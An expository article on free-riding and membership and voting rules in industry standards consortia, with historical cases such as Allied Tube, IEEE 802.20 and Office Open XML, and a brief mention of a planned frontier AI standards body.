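# Membership rules and free-riding in industry standards consortia, and what they imply for voluntary frontier AI safety bodies

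## Standards, consortia and the free-rider problem

A standards consortium is a private association of firms, often direct competitors, that writes or promotes a technical standard for shared use. Its rules cover who may join, what members pay and disclose, and how they vote. Those rules matter because of free-riding. A standard usually benefits firms that did nothing to produce it, so each firm has a reason to leave the work and expense to others. Makers of computers and telecommunications equipment have run consortia for decades. Several developers of the most capable AI systems now want voluntary bodies of their own to set common practices for safety testing.

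### Kinds of standard

A technical standard is a written specification that many makers follow, such as the distance between two rails, the layout of a plug or the test for a cable's fire resistance. Following it is usually voluntary, at least at first. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) divides standards into measurement, quality and compatibility standards, and treats quality standards as the ones that manage the risks of new technology. The distinction between compatibility and safety standards matters most for how consortia behave.

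Railway gauge is the textbook example of a compatibility standard, a specification that lets products from different makers work together. Balto, a US Federal Trade Commission official speaking on antitrust law, observed that travellers could get the full benefit of a national railway only if every company used the same gauge. Otherwise passengers and cargo had to change trains wherever one company's track met another's. A railway that adopts the common gauge benefits both itself and the lines it connects with. Economists call the benefit to those other lines a network externality. An externality is any effect of one party's choice on others who had no part in making it.

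A safety standard specifies tests or precautions that reduce harm, much of which would fall on people other than the adopter. Balto's speech also has an example of this, though he used it to make a point about fair procedure. An association's voluntary code traditionally required high-rise buildings to use steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors, and many local governments wrote the code into their own safety rules. If the wiring shorts and starts a fire, tenants and neighbours suffer much of the damage. A builder who pays for better conduit therefore gets only part of the benefit, and his conduit works no better when other builders use the same kind.

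Many everyday objects are subject to both compatibility and safety standards. On a plug, the spacing of the pins is a matter of compatibility, while the insulation around them is a matter of safety. A firm can't sell a plug with the wrong spacing, but it can make one slightly cheaper by skimping on the insulation, and most buyers won't be able to tell.

That difference probably explains some of the history. According to the World Bank, compatibility standards helped each wave of industrial technology to spread, whereas industries often resisted quality standards until the harm to the public became a political problem. Its early example of safety standards is those for steam boilers, which came through regulation. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues more generally that different kinds of externality typically end up under different mixtures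 of private and public governance. If this is right, a consortium's success with standards for plugs and data formats is weak evidence of how well it would do with standards for precautions.

### Formal bodies and consortia

Firms that want a common standard can take the work to a formal standards body, an accredited organisation such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the engineers' association IEEE. Its procedures must meet published rules on openness, balance and due process. Openness means that anyone with a material interest may take part. Balance means that no single group, such as the manufacturers, may dominate the committee. Due process includes notice of meetings, a fair hearing for objections and a right of appeal. A consortium does not need this accreditation, so its founders write the rules and can make them as open or as closed as competition law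 allows.

Formal standards bodies have advantages. *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions* (van Wegberg, 2003) uses "grand coalition" for a body that includes every participant in the standardising process, and its main example is formal bodies. Such a body can draw on the widest range of knowledge. If it decides by consensus, its standard has legitimacy because nobody held out against it, and firms across the field already know what to expect.

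Setting standards by consensus also tends to be slow, for reasons that are hard to fix. More members bring more candidate technologies to consider, and people from different trades need time to agree on what their terms mean. Any member who would rather have no standard than a rival's can block agreement, and a delegate whose employer has that preference can stall for months while appearing diligent. Balto made the same complaint from a legal perspective, arguing that in a fast-moving industry, a standard that competitors reach by consensus may be obsolete before anyone has implemented it.

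From the late 1980s, firms in computing and telecommunications turned increasingly to consortia, in large part for speed. In van Wegberg's model, a firm that chooses a consortium gives up some compatibility for a quicker decision, and how much it will give up depends on how much of its revenue relies on compatibility. A small group of like-minded companies can agree on a specification sooner, and competition from a rival group gives it a reason to hurry.

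Large companies also wanted more control. They had already sought it inside the open bodies by sending more staff to meetings, hiring people who had built reputations there and trying to influence who would chair the working groups. The bodies responded with rules to suppress these tactics. But as van Wegberg points out, rules that curb a firm's influence also give it a reason to leave and set up a competing coalition, where it has more influence. Choosing the standards body whose rules suit the firm best is known as forum shopping, and the spread of consortia gave firms many more bodies to choose from.

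A consortium's founders can also choose their partners, leaving out firms that are slow, hostile or have opposing interests. Van Wegberg cites work by Bloch from 1995 which suggests that the temptation to exclude is strongest among direct rivals, so firms are less likely to all join a single body the more easily their products substitute for one another. The excluded firms may then start their own consortium. The DVD came out of such a split. Philips, Sony and 3M backed one design for a high-capacity disc, while Toshiba and Time Warner backed another. The two camps eventually combined their designs in a single consortium, after disagreements over the format that delayed the first products.

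The argument that consortia are faster is reasonable but not conclusive. Van Wegberg thinks it likely, "but by no means certain", that an all-inclusive body takes longer. He also notes that rival groups do not always produce incompatible technologies, since members of the slower group may adopt the faster group's standard. His argument is about compatibility, whereas the danger of two competing safety bodies is that a firm can sign up to whichever set of precautions is cheaper.

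### Public goods and club goods

A public good is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish. Street lighting is the usual example. A published standard comes close, because any firm can build to it without leaving less for others. *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets* (Tassey, 1999) describes standards as technical infrastructure with considerable public-good content. Unlike street lighting, a compatibility standard becomes more valuable to its existing users with each new user.

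People are reluctant to pay for public goods they can have for nothing. Mancur Olson worked out the consequences for organised groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and a small invented example illustrates his argument. Suppose ten firms would each gain $300,000 from a common test method that costs $1 million to write. Together they would gain $3 million, but no firm would pay for the method alone. If five of them split the bill, each pays $200,000 and comes out $100,000 ahead, while the five that don't pay come out $300,000 ahead. Any of the five payers would therefore like to quit, and one of them can, because the remaining four would pay $250,000 each and still come out $50,000 ahead. If a second payer quit, the remaining three would owe about $333,000 each, which is more than the method is worth to them, so the project would collapse and the firm that quit would lose its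 $50,000 gain.

In this example, the standard still gets made despite free-riding, but four firms pay for something that benefits all ten. If the same $3 million of benefit were spread over a hundred firms, each would receive $30,000. At least 34 firms would have to pay, and if only 34 did, each would gain less than $600 after paying its share. It is hard to imagine anyone organising that. Olson's central point about size was that small groups often manage to provide for themselves, while large ones usually fail even when the total gain is the same.

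Olson identified two ways around the free-rider problem, and both recur in the history of standards. One member may gain enough from the result to pay the whole cost itself. In the example, a firm that expected to gain $1.2 million would write the test method alone and let the others use it. This is a good deal for the small firms and a tolerable one for the large firm. Otherwise, the group can offer what Olson called selective incentives, benefits that go only to those who contribute, such as a vote on the draft or an early look at it.

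Selective incentives lead to the idea of a club. In "An Economic Theory of Clubs", also from 1965, James Buchanan analysed goods that people share with some others but not with everyone, such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the cost for the rest but adds to the crowding, and the club should stop admitting people when the added crowding outweighs the saving. Benefits that members share but can withhold from outsiders are called club goods. One example is a certification mark that only members may print on their products.

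A standards committee can become crowded, even though any number of firms can use the text it produces. Van Wegberg's reasons for delay in large bodies describe how this happens. Each new member of a consortium adds a contribution to the budget and another voice in the meeting. Excluding firms also has a drawback when the standard is for compatibility, because their products will not connect.

Standards range from public to private goods. Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, named this range in the title of his 1983 article, "Standards as Public, Collective and Private Goods", which Albert Link later included in his collection *The Economics of Standards*. A specification that anyone may download and use without charge is close to a pure public good, while one that a single company owns and licenses is private. Consortium standards lie in between, and the membership rules largely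 determine where. Balto noted that when only some competitors take part in writing a standard, access to the finished text is usually restricted as well. A consortium can also publish the specification but reserve the vote, the drafts and the mark for its members.

Blankart and Knieps (1993) conclude in *State and standards* that there may be too little standardisation if each firm acts only for itself. Committees can make up part of the shortfall, but how much depends on whether they can get their own members to contribute.

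### Where a firm can free-ride

A firm can free-ride at three separate points, and a consortium that has dealt with one of them may be helpless at the next.

A firm can let others write the standard. Engineers have to attend meetings, draft text, build prototypes and run tests, and their employers pay for their time. A firm that doesn't take part can still use the finished standard. But the firms that do the work tend to be what van Wegberg calls sponsors, companies that actively promote a particular specification and expect to gain more than the other participants if it succeeds. The sponsor often invented the technology. A firm that leaves the drafting to a sponsor saves on salaries but may get a standard that suits another company's product better than its own.

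A member can withhold something the standard needs, most often a patent. Balto quoted the economists Anton and Yao, who explained that when a standard effectively requires a proprietary technology, adopting the standard can give that technology market power it did not have before. A member that discloses its patent only after everyone has built factories around the chosen design can charge far more than it could have at the start. Economists generally call this hold-up and distinguish it from free-riding in the narrow sense, but the two belong together here because the silent member uses everyone else's contributions while withholding its own. Members can also withhold information. A manufacturer that has learned from an accident how its equipment fails can sit on a safety committee and learn about its rivals' failures without disclosing its own.

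A firm can also free-ride by letting others bear the cost of complying. It usually has little reason to do this with a compatibility standard, since a railway that lays a nonstandard gauge loses through traffic. A safety standard has no such built-in penalty. A firm that skips the tests saves money and, until something goes wrong, enjoys the same public confidence as the firms that ran them. When something does go wrong, customers may lose confidence in the careful firms too. Membership dues don't solve this problem, because members can pay them in full and still ignore the standard.

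These questions became practical for AI companies in September 2026, when OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in July for an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry oversees its own brokers, and expected its funding to be substantial and to come mostly from industry. The three companies hope to launch the body by early 2027 under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report in The Information cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).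 Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had by then accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but disagreed about who should write them and who should get to take part.

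## Who may join, and how members vote

Gomez's complaint, that a few large companies would write the rules for everyone else, is an old one in standards work. Existing bodies handle it very differently. Some let in anyone with an email address. Others charge dues and give every member one vote, give bigger companies more votes, or let only a few founders vote.

### From open mailing lists to inner circles

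The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that computers use to exchange data online, has no members. Anyone can take part by joining a working group's mailing list, and the IETF says more than 7,000 people are active in a given year. It expects participants to act as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time. It charges only for meetings. For the July 2026 meeting in Vienna, a week's pass bought early was $1,180 in person and $335 remotely (IETF, 2026). The IETF waives the remote fee with no questions asked (IETF, 2025).

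The IETF doesn't vote because it has no membership list to define who could. Instead, the chair of a working group decides whether the group has reached "rough consensus", meaning it has properly considered every serious objection, even if some people remain unhappy with the answer.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains standards such as the style sheets that control how web pages look, is open to any organisation that pays its dues. Under W3C's *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023), each member has one representative on the committee that oversees the work and can send people to the groups that draft the text. Under the fee tables that W3C introduced in July 2024, an American company with revenue of $1 billion or more pays $77,000 a year, a non-profit pays $7,900 and a new member with a handful of employees pays $2,250. The sample fees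 in W3C's *Membership Fees* for April 2026 are unchanged. A large company therefore pays almost ten times as much as a non-profit for the same representation on the committee.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) ties votes to size. Under ETSI's *Contribution classes*, a university pays €2,100 a year and has three votes, while a company with more than €8 billion in relevant turnover pays €162,450 and has 29. The company pays 77 times as much for just under ten times the votes. Small members therefore pay less per vote, but it takes ten of them to outvote one company at the top of the scale. The scale stops at €8 billion, so a much larger company still has 29 votes. A company gains no extra votes if a subsidiary joins separately.

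Many consortia sort their members into tiers. In the Bluetooth Special Interest Group, which owns the short-range wireless standard, a few promoter companies hold permanent board seats. Associate members pay dues and can join the working groups. Adopters pay no dues and get a licence to use the finished specification and the Bluetooth name, but have no part in drafting. MacKie-Mason and Netz, in *Manipulating interface standards as an anticompetitive strategy*, describe a similar arrangement at the forum for USB 2.0, the computer cable standard. Its promoters voted, while its participants could only join the discussion.

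Some bodies put a fairly exact price on influence. The Wireless Power Consortium, a wireless charging group, charges regular members $20,000 plus $10,000 for each "ecosystem", or product area, and they must take part in at least one (*2026 Membership Fees*, 2026). Adopters pay $18,000 and can take part only by invitation, so a regular member pays at least $12,000 a year more to take part without one. The Object Management Group (OMG), a software consortium, charges for votes by committee. OMG's *Membership Fees* lists a price of $75,000 for a company in the top revenue band to vote in both main technical committees, or half that to vote only in the committee for particular industries.

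Voting rights and access to drafts that only paying members get are what Olson called selective incentives, and membership tiers are a sensible way to distribute them. Tiers also formally allow free-riding. Bluetooth's promoters want as many adopters as possible, because every new headset that uses the standard makes their own phones and laptops more useful. They can give the standard away as long as they control what goes into it.

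MacKie-Mason and Netz argue that a consortium can use that control to manipulate a standard against competitors if its members have enough market power to make the industry adopt the standard, and if its rules keep viable rivals out of the membership or away from the decisions. One method is to delay publication so that members' products reach the shops first. Another is to publish only half of an interface, so that outsiders can build, say, the device that plugs into a computer but not the part inside the computer that it communicates with.

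MacKie-Mason and Netz point out that meeting both conditions doesn't prove that a consortium has done anything wrong. But the conditions describe many small clubs of industry leaders quite well, which is why formal standards bodies have to accept limits on whom they exclude.

### What accreditation demands

In the United States, those limits come from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards-writing bodies but writes no standards itself. Accredited bodies must admit everyone with a material interest, avoid undue financial barriers, and not make voting conditional on membership in the sponsoring organisation. Nearly every paid consortium described above would fail the last requirement.

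ANSI's balance rule sorts voters into interest categories, typically producers, users and people with a general interest. No category should make up a majority of the voting body. For safety standards, the usual limit is one third. ANSI treats producer domination as more dangerous when a standard concerns harm to others, which seems right. A committee made up only of manufacturers could not meet either limit.

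Consensus, in ANSI's sense, is more than a simple majority but need not be unanimity, provided the body has tried to resolve every objection.

In 2000 the World Trade Organization (WTO) committee on technical barriers to trade, which deals with product rules that hinder imports, adopted six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. Openness means that the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members can join without discrimination at every stage of the work. Consensus means a procedure that takes account of all the parties concerned and tries to reconcile their arguments.

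A consortium is free to ignore all of this, but its standards are then less useful to governments. Under WTO rules, a regulation based on a relevant international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In a 2012 dispute over American "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat an intergovernmental scheme as an international standard because new countries could join only by invitation. Standards from a private consortium that admits members only by invitation would presumably be refused that status too.

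### What an open door costs

An open body gains wider knowledge and legitimacy, but it also lets in firms that want different outcomes. In "Coordination through Committees and Markets" (1988), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled two firms that each want their own design to become the standard but would rather use the other's than have no common standard.

Farrell and Saloner compared three ways for firms to choose a common standard. In a committee, the firms negotiate until one gives way. In a market, either firm can launch its own design and hope the other follows, but sometimes both launch at once and end up incompatible. The committee reached agreement more often but more slowly, and on balance it did better than the market, even when they counted the losses from delay. A hybrid, in which firms negotiate but can also launch a product in the meantime, did better still.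 Van Wegberg, citing their work, adds that the hybrid can leave companies with incompatible technologies, because a member may build up a customer base to pressure the committee into adopting its design.

Economists call this kind of delay a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give in first. Its length depends on what each firm loses by waiting and what it gains if its rival concedes. Suppose the standard is worth $10 million to the firm whose design wins and $6 million to the other, and that both values shrink by 5% for each month of argument. A firm that could settle for $6 million today loses $300,000 by holding out for another month, but gains another $4 million if its rival concedes. Holding out is just worthwhile if the rival has about a 7.5% chance of conceding each month, since 7.5% of $4 million is $300,000. If both firms concede at that rate, the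 argument lasts nearly seven months on average.

Now suppose the losing firm would get $9 million. The firms have much less to fight over, and the same calculation gives an average delay of about five weeks. In both cases, each firm ends up on average with no more than it would have had by conceding at the first meeting, because the losses from delay cancel out the extra money from winning.

If this is how committees work, they should slow down when more money depends on the outcome. The economist Timothy Simcoe tested this prediction in "Standard Setting Committees" (2012), using IETF records of drafts and discussions from 1993 to 2003, when the internet went from a network run largely by researchers to a commercial one. Over that period, the time needed to turn a first draft into a finished standard roughly doubled.

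Simcoe measured commercial conflict in each IETF working group by using email addresses to classify the people who wrote to its mailing list. He counted "suits" and "beards", IETF regulars' joking names for people from companies and people from universities and similar places. Groups with more suits took longer to produce standards.

Harder problems might both attract companies and take longer, so this correlation alone would prove little. But Simcoe compared standards with other IETF documents that go through much the same process without becoming standards, and that rivals have less reason to fight over. He found the link between commercial participation and delay only for standards, which suggests that the cause was conflict over who would gain and not just technical difficulty. The comparison can't exclude every other explanation, since a group may save its hardest problems for the documents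 that matter most, but it is much better evidence than the usual complaints from participants.

Members can respond to delay by agreeing on less. Van Wegberg describes "meta-standards", which fix some features of a technology and leave the details for later. Members reach agreement sooner, and companies don't commit to wholly incompatible designs while they wait. But products built to a partial standard may be only partly compatible. The danger is probably worse for safety standards, because members can easily agree that firms should test their products while leaving open which results count as a failure.

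### Packing the meeting

In an open body that decides by vote, a firm that is losing the argument can bring in more voters. The National Fire Protection Association owned the American electrical code, which traditionally required steel conduit in tall buildings, and its members could vote on changes at its annual meeting. In 1980 they were due to decide whether to allow plastic conduit, a product made by a company called Indian Head. A professional panel had already backed the change.

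Steel producers, led by Allied Tube & Conduit, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. They spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied's recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

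Indian Head appealed within the association, which found that the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking any of them, and let the result stand. Indian Head then sued. A jury put its losses at $3.8 million before the automatic tripling of antitrust damages. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused Allied the immunity that companies have when they lobby a government. The steel group had paid somewhat over $430 a vote, which was very little for such a valuable result.

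Patterson (2003), in *Antitrust and the Costs of Standard-Setting*, stresses that the manipulation in this case came from a single member, not from the organisation acting collectively. This is a little generous to the other steel companies, but the distinction is useful. MacKie-Mason and Netz worry about consortia that keep competitors out, but the fire association had let everybody in, and a competitor still kept a rival's product off the approved list.

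An attendance requirement would have stopped Allied's recruits, but not a company that plans further ahead. At the IEEE, working groups on networking traditionally gave a vote to each individual who attended enough meetings. A firm that could afford to send many employees, or to hire consultants, could build a voting bloc. In June 2006 the IEEE's standards board suspended the 802.20 working group, which was writing a standard for mobile broadband, until that October, citing a lack of transparency and possible dominance by one interest. Competitors had complained about the influence of Qualcomm, a chip company with a large stake in the technology, and about participants who hadn't disclosed their ties to the company.

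In a third episode, in 2007, national standards bodies voted on whether to make Office Open XML, Microsoft's format for documents and spreadsheets, an international standard. Each body first decided its position, often in a committee that local firms could join for a fee. In Sweden more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined shortly before the vote and turned an expected no into a large majority for yes. It emerged that a Microsoft employee had offered some partners marketing help in connection with the vote. Sweden's standards institute then annulled the result on the narrower ground that one company had voted twice, and Sweden abstained.

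Several countries also upgraded to full participation in the international committee shortly before the ballot, which gave their votes more weight. The format still failed in September 2007. It got support from 53% of the full participants but needed two thirds, and votes against came to 26%, above the 25% maximum. It passed the following year after revisions. It's hard to say how much the recruiting changed the final outcome, since Microsoft's format was already widely used and had genuine supporters. But the case shows that voting through national bodies doesn't remove the problem, because a firm can recruit allies to join those bodies.

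### Remedies, and what they cost

The IEEE responded in the 802.20 case with entity voting, which gives each company one vote however many engineers it sends. The group switched to this in 2007 and produced an approved standard the next year. Entity voting removes the advantage of a large travel budget, but it also reduces the influence of independent experts and gives a company with one delegate and little interest the same vote as one that has done most of the work. It would not have helped in Sweden, where the recruits were separate companies. ETSI's rule against extra votes for subsidiaries has the same gap, since it covers firms with a common owner but not firms that merely depend on the same supplier.

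Balance categories are designed to address that problem, since a hundred resellers in one category still can't form a majority. But the categories are hard to define. *DPP Membership Fees*, from the American information technology standards body INCITS, puts manufacturers, retailers, banks and insurers in a single category for industry and commerce. An insurer that pays for accidents and a manufacturer that pays for precautions want different things from a safety standard. A body that groups them together could keep every category within its limit and still know little about whether it is balanced. Consultants are also hard to classify, because their category depends on who their clients are.

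Attendance rules are simpler. Law Insider's *Authorized deviations from the ETSI Technical Working Procedures* includes a voting rule from an ETSI group on quantum-resistant encryption. Each member has one vote, but can cast it only after attending at least two of the last three physical meetings. Founding members could vote from the start. Such a rule makes it useless to recruit members just before a vote. But a small firm or charity must pay for two trips before it can vote, and the founders control early choices that may be hard to undo.

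The IETF avoids the problem by not counting votes. Resnick (2014) gives two examples in *On Consensus* of how this is meant to work. In the first, a hundred people support a draft and five object that it will congest the network. If nobody has answered the objection, there is no consensus. In the second, about five experts have settled on a well-known algorithm, but a colleague who prefers his own algorithm recruits a hundred people, mostly from his company, to write in supporting it. The chair asks each of them for new information and none has any, so the chair can declare rough consensus for the well-known algorithm despite their objections.

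Working groups sometimes hum instead of raising hands, so that nobody mistakes the result for a vote. A chair can use the hum to find out which option to discuss first, but it doesn't settle anything. Resnick concedes that overruling a hundred people is probably the hardest decision a chair could face, and that an appeals body would have great difficulty reviewing it.

The harder case in practice is likely to be a crowd of newcomers who know the subject and will have to live with the result. Resnick would still ask whether they have raised an issue the group hasn't answered. Under rough consensus, the chair judges this, so the process is vulnerable to a biased chair rather than to a packed ballot. The test works well if the chair is fair, but poorly if the chair has an undisclosed interest. In the 802.20 affair, some of the complaints were about the chair's affiliations.

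Committing to a procedure before anyone knows which design it favours may help. Delacey, Herman and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Behavior in Standard-Setting Organizations*, studied standards for mobile internet at the IEEE and for DSL, which carries broadband over telephone lines. They concluded that when the parties commit in advance to a formal process, as they did for DSL, they can choose the better technology dispassionately. Two case studies can't show how often this happens, and it helped that engineers could compare the DSL candidates by measuring their performance.

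A government that relies on the standards can change the voting rules from outside. The European Commission asks ETSI and two other bodies for standards that support EU law, and ETSI's members include large companies from other continents. The European Union (2022) decided that only delegates of national standards bodies may take the main decisions on these requests, and that the Commission should send requests only to organisations that follow this rule. According to Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes*, the wider strategy was meant to prevent undue influence from non-European actors.

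Under ETSI's *Terms of Reference of the National Standardisation Bodies Group*, those national delegates now have the exclusive right to accept or refuse a request and to start, change or stop the resulting work. A large company cannot use the 29 votes it pays for in those decisions. It is less clear whether this produces better standards, because companies can also campaign within national bodies, as they did over Office Open XML.

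Low turnout creates a less obvious form of the same risk, because a small organised group can win when most members don't vote. W3C addressed this in its 2025 rules by raising the thresholds for appeal votes in which few members take part. Members who don't vote are free-riding on those who read the drafts. A higher threshold protects them from some of the consequences of not voting, but it may also make a justified appeal harder to win.

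### Why rivals form rival groups

Firms look for a forum with favourable voting rules or patent terms, but they also care which other firms belong to it. Robert Axelrod, Will Mitchell and three colleagues modelled how this preference for certain fellow members divides an industry in "Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances" (1995).

The model has two main assumptions. A firm gains more from an alliance when its other members are larger, because a standard with big backers is more likely to succeed. It gains less when those members are its rivals, especially close rivals that sell similar products to the same customers, because they would share in the success. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no single firm would do better by switching sides.

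An example with four imaginary firms of equal size shows how this splits an industry. Two make workstations and two make large business computers. Each firm scores plus one for every distant rival in its alliance and minus three for its close rival. If all four join one alliance, each scores minus one, so any of them would rather be alone, with a score of zero. If a workstation maker leaves, the two makers of business computers are still allied with each other, and one of them can do better by joining the firm that left. That creates two alliances, each with one workstation maker and one maker of business computers. Every firm now scores plus one, and none switches alliances because doing so would lower its score to minus two.

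Axelrod and his colleagues applied the model to a split over Unix, an operating system that AT&T had developed and licensed to many computer makers. When AT&T began working with Sun, a fast-growing workstation company, on a unified version, competitors feared that Sun would get the new software first and on better terms. In 1988 a group including IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and Apollo set up the Open Software Foundation to develop an alternative. AT&T, Sun and their supporters responded by forming Unix International.

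The study covered nine companies, which could have split between two alliances in 256 ways. The researchers estimated each firm's size and classed pairs of firms as close or distant rivals by the kind of computers they made. Very few of the possible divisions were stable, and the best of these put almost every company on the side it had actually chosen. Sun and Apollo, which competed fiercely in workstations, ended up in different alliances.

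This is a good result for such a simple model, since a random division would rarely come so close. But it is based on one episode with nine firms, and the researchers knew the outcome when they decided how to measure rivalry. The model also doesn't predict whether a split will last. The two Unix camps merged in 1994, by which time Microsoft was a bigger threat to all the firms than they were to each other.

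Firms in this model want a large alliance because they benefit from compatibility, so this incentive would be much weaker for a safety standard. A developer may still want its closest competitors in the same body so that they can't undercut it by skipping the precautions, but that depends on whether membership binds them to anything.

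## Who pays to write the standard

Most of the cost of writing a standard does not appear in the consortium's accounts. Members' dues help to run the organisation, but the engineers who draft the text stay on their employers' payrolls.

### What a standard costs

*Cost estimation*, a rough calculation of the cost of writing ISO's guidance on social responsibility (ISO 26000), uses deliberately low figures and still arrives at $72 million from early 2003 to September 2009. The international working group accounts for $51 million, and the national committees that followed its work account for the rest.

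Most of the national committees' $21 million cost is for people's time. The calculation assumes 80 committees of 12 people, seven rounds of meetings, and eight days' work per person in each round, including preparation at home. That makes 53,760 working days, which at $325 a day cost about $17.5 million. Most of the rest is travel.

Most standards involve fewer people, but a technical standard may also need prototypes and laboratory tests. *The structure of IT standardization* (Oksala, Rutkowski and colleagues, 1996) cites a conservative estimate of about $10 million for one of the standards for Ethernet, the technology that connects computers in an office by cable. Both totals are rough, and a company may not know its own share. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Participation in Standardization*, de Vries and Veurink (2017) were still developing a method to help companies work out whether taking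 part was worth the money.

The people who write standards also need support staff. ANSI's *Why Aren't Standards Free* lists tasks such as scheduling meetings, circulating minutes and drafts, and notifying the public. International standards also rely on the central offices of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC.

All this work produces a document that anyone can copy for almost nothing. Copyright protects the wording but doesn't stop a firm from building a product that follows the standard, although a patent might.

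Philips, Osram, GE and others contributed to ZigBee Light Link, a standard for wireless lighting that the ZigBee Alliance began developing in 2010. Companies that had taken no part in the work later sold complementary products, such as wireless dimmer switches, according to *Exploring Security Economics in IoT Standardization Efforts* (2018). A light bulb maker probably welcomes this kind of free-rider, since a good dimmer makes its bulbs more attractive, but would be less pleased if the free-rider sold competing bulbs.

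### When one firm will pay for everyone

Whether a standard gets written despite free-riding depends on how its benefits are divided. If one firm's benefit exceeds the cost of writing the standard, that firm will write it alone if it has to. If no single firm's benefit exceeds the cost but their combined benefit does, the standard is worth writing, but the firms have to share the cost. If even the combined benefit is less than the cost, the standard isn't worth writing.

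Suppose C is $10 million, about the same as the Ethernet estimate, and three firms would gain $12 million, $5 million and $3 million. The first firm pays the whole cost and nets $2 million, while the other two pay nothing and keep their full gains. The firm that paid therefore has the smallest net gain, a pattern Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

Now suppose the largest benefit is only $8 million. Together the firms would gain $16 million from a standard that costs $10 million, but none of them will write it alone. They could split the cost in proportion to benefit, each paying 62.5 cents per dollar of benefit. Their shares would be $5 million, $3.125 million and $1.875 million, leaving them $3 million, $1.875 million and $1.125 million ahead.

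This bargain is fair but fragile. If the largest firm leaves, it loses the standard, because the other two would gain only $8 million between them, too little for them to fund it themselves. Either smaller firm can leave and still benefit from the standard, but if both leave, the largest won't pay the whole cost and the standard won't be written.

The firms could agree that work starts only when all three have signed. Each would then know that refusing to pay would end the project. But the threat isn't entirely believable, because if one firm refused, the other two might still do better by waiving the rule.

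Sharing the cost also requires firms to reveal what the standard is worth to them, and they have a reason to understate it. If the largest firm claimed a benefit of $5 million instead of $8 million, its share of the cost would fall from $5 million to about $3.8 million. W3C and similar bodies instead base their fees on revenue, which is easier to check but only loosely related to what a company gains.

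Free-riders can also reduce the benefits of writing a standard. A firm that expects to gain $12 million may find that rivals build to its standard without having paid, and competition from them might cut its gain to $9 million. If the firm foresaw this, it wouldn't write the standard.

### Free-riders on Ethernet

10BaseT, which the IEEE approved in 1990, let Ethernet run over twisted pairs of copper wire, much like telephone cabling, instead of coaxial cable. Weiss and Toyofuku (1996), in *Free-ridership in the standards-setting process*, studied this standard to find out whether free-riding happens. They set criteria for free-riding, gathered data to see whether the case met them, and concluded that free-riding occurred both while the standard was being developed and later in the market for products that used it.

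A firm that sells equipment built to a standard it didn't help write competes with the firms that did, and may take some of the profit that would have repaid them. Spring and Weiss (1994) wrote in *Financing the Standards Development Process* that Weiss and Toyofuku set out to learn who bears most of the costs of developing standards and who gets the most significant benefits.

The case is good evidence that free-riding happens, but not that it does much harm. The IEEE produced 10BaseT, and products built to it sold very well, so enough firms must have thought the work worth paying for. Free-riding does the most damage when it stops a standard from being written, which leaves no product market to study. One successful standard can't show how often free-riding prevents others.

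It's also hard to say whether the firms that wrote 10BaseT would have been better off without the free-riders. Every extra supplier took some of their sales but also gave customers another reason to choose Ethernet over competing types of network.

### What participants get in return

A firm that helps write a standard gets things that the published text can't provide. It learns early where the technology is going, and it can steer the design towards what it already makes or has patented. Fiedler, Larrain and Prufer (2023) say the evidence is mixed on whether such lobbying leads to worse technology. They cite a 2011 study by Bekkers and others, which found that whether a firm declared a patent essential to the standard depended more on the firm's involvement in the process than on the patent's technical merit.

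But most firms that take part have no such patents. *Collaboration and Networking in Cooperative Standard Setting* (Bar and Leiponen, 2009) examines why they join by studying 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies that writes specifications for mobile phone networks. 3GPP had 338 members in 2000, but only 62 firms served on the committees responsible for drafting. By 2005, 18 firms had declared American patents essential to the new network.

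The study followed 44 firms through 62 proposals for work on the radio part of the network from 2000 to 2003. A firm that supported a proposal joined a small committee and shared the drafting. The work fell heavily on a few companies. Ericsson, Siemens and Nokia each served on more than 30 committees, and the busiest 15 firms filled about three quarters of the 44 firms' committee places. The study's figures imply that another 35 firms sent people to the meetings but never supported a proposal.

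3GPP required at least four supporters for each proposal. If a proposal had exactly four, any supporter could end it by withdrawing, so none could count on the other three to continue alone. This is a milder version of the rule that work starts only when everyone has signed, and it's more believable because the supporters couldn't waive it themselves.

Bar and Leiponen suspected that firms joined committees partly for the contacts. For each proposal, they counted the new partners a firm would have to work with directly and the new contacts it would gain through those partners. In one version of their model, each new direct partner cut the odds of joining by about 43%, while each new indirect contact raised them by about 7%. Both effects were larger when the model allowed for differences between proposals. They take this to mean that working with strangers is a burden, but that firms value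 the information they get through well-connected partners.

That interpretation is plausible, though firms may also keep meeting the same partners because they are interested in the same part of the technology. Firms also seemed more likely to join when their patents differed from those of the company making the proposal, which is what we would expect if they wanted to learn from that company rather than fight it. But this result disappeared once the main model accounted for differences between proposals.

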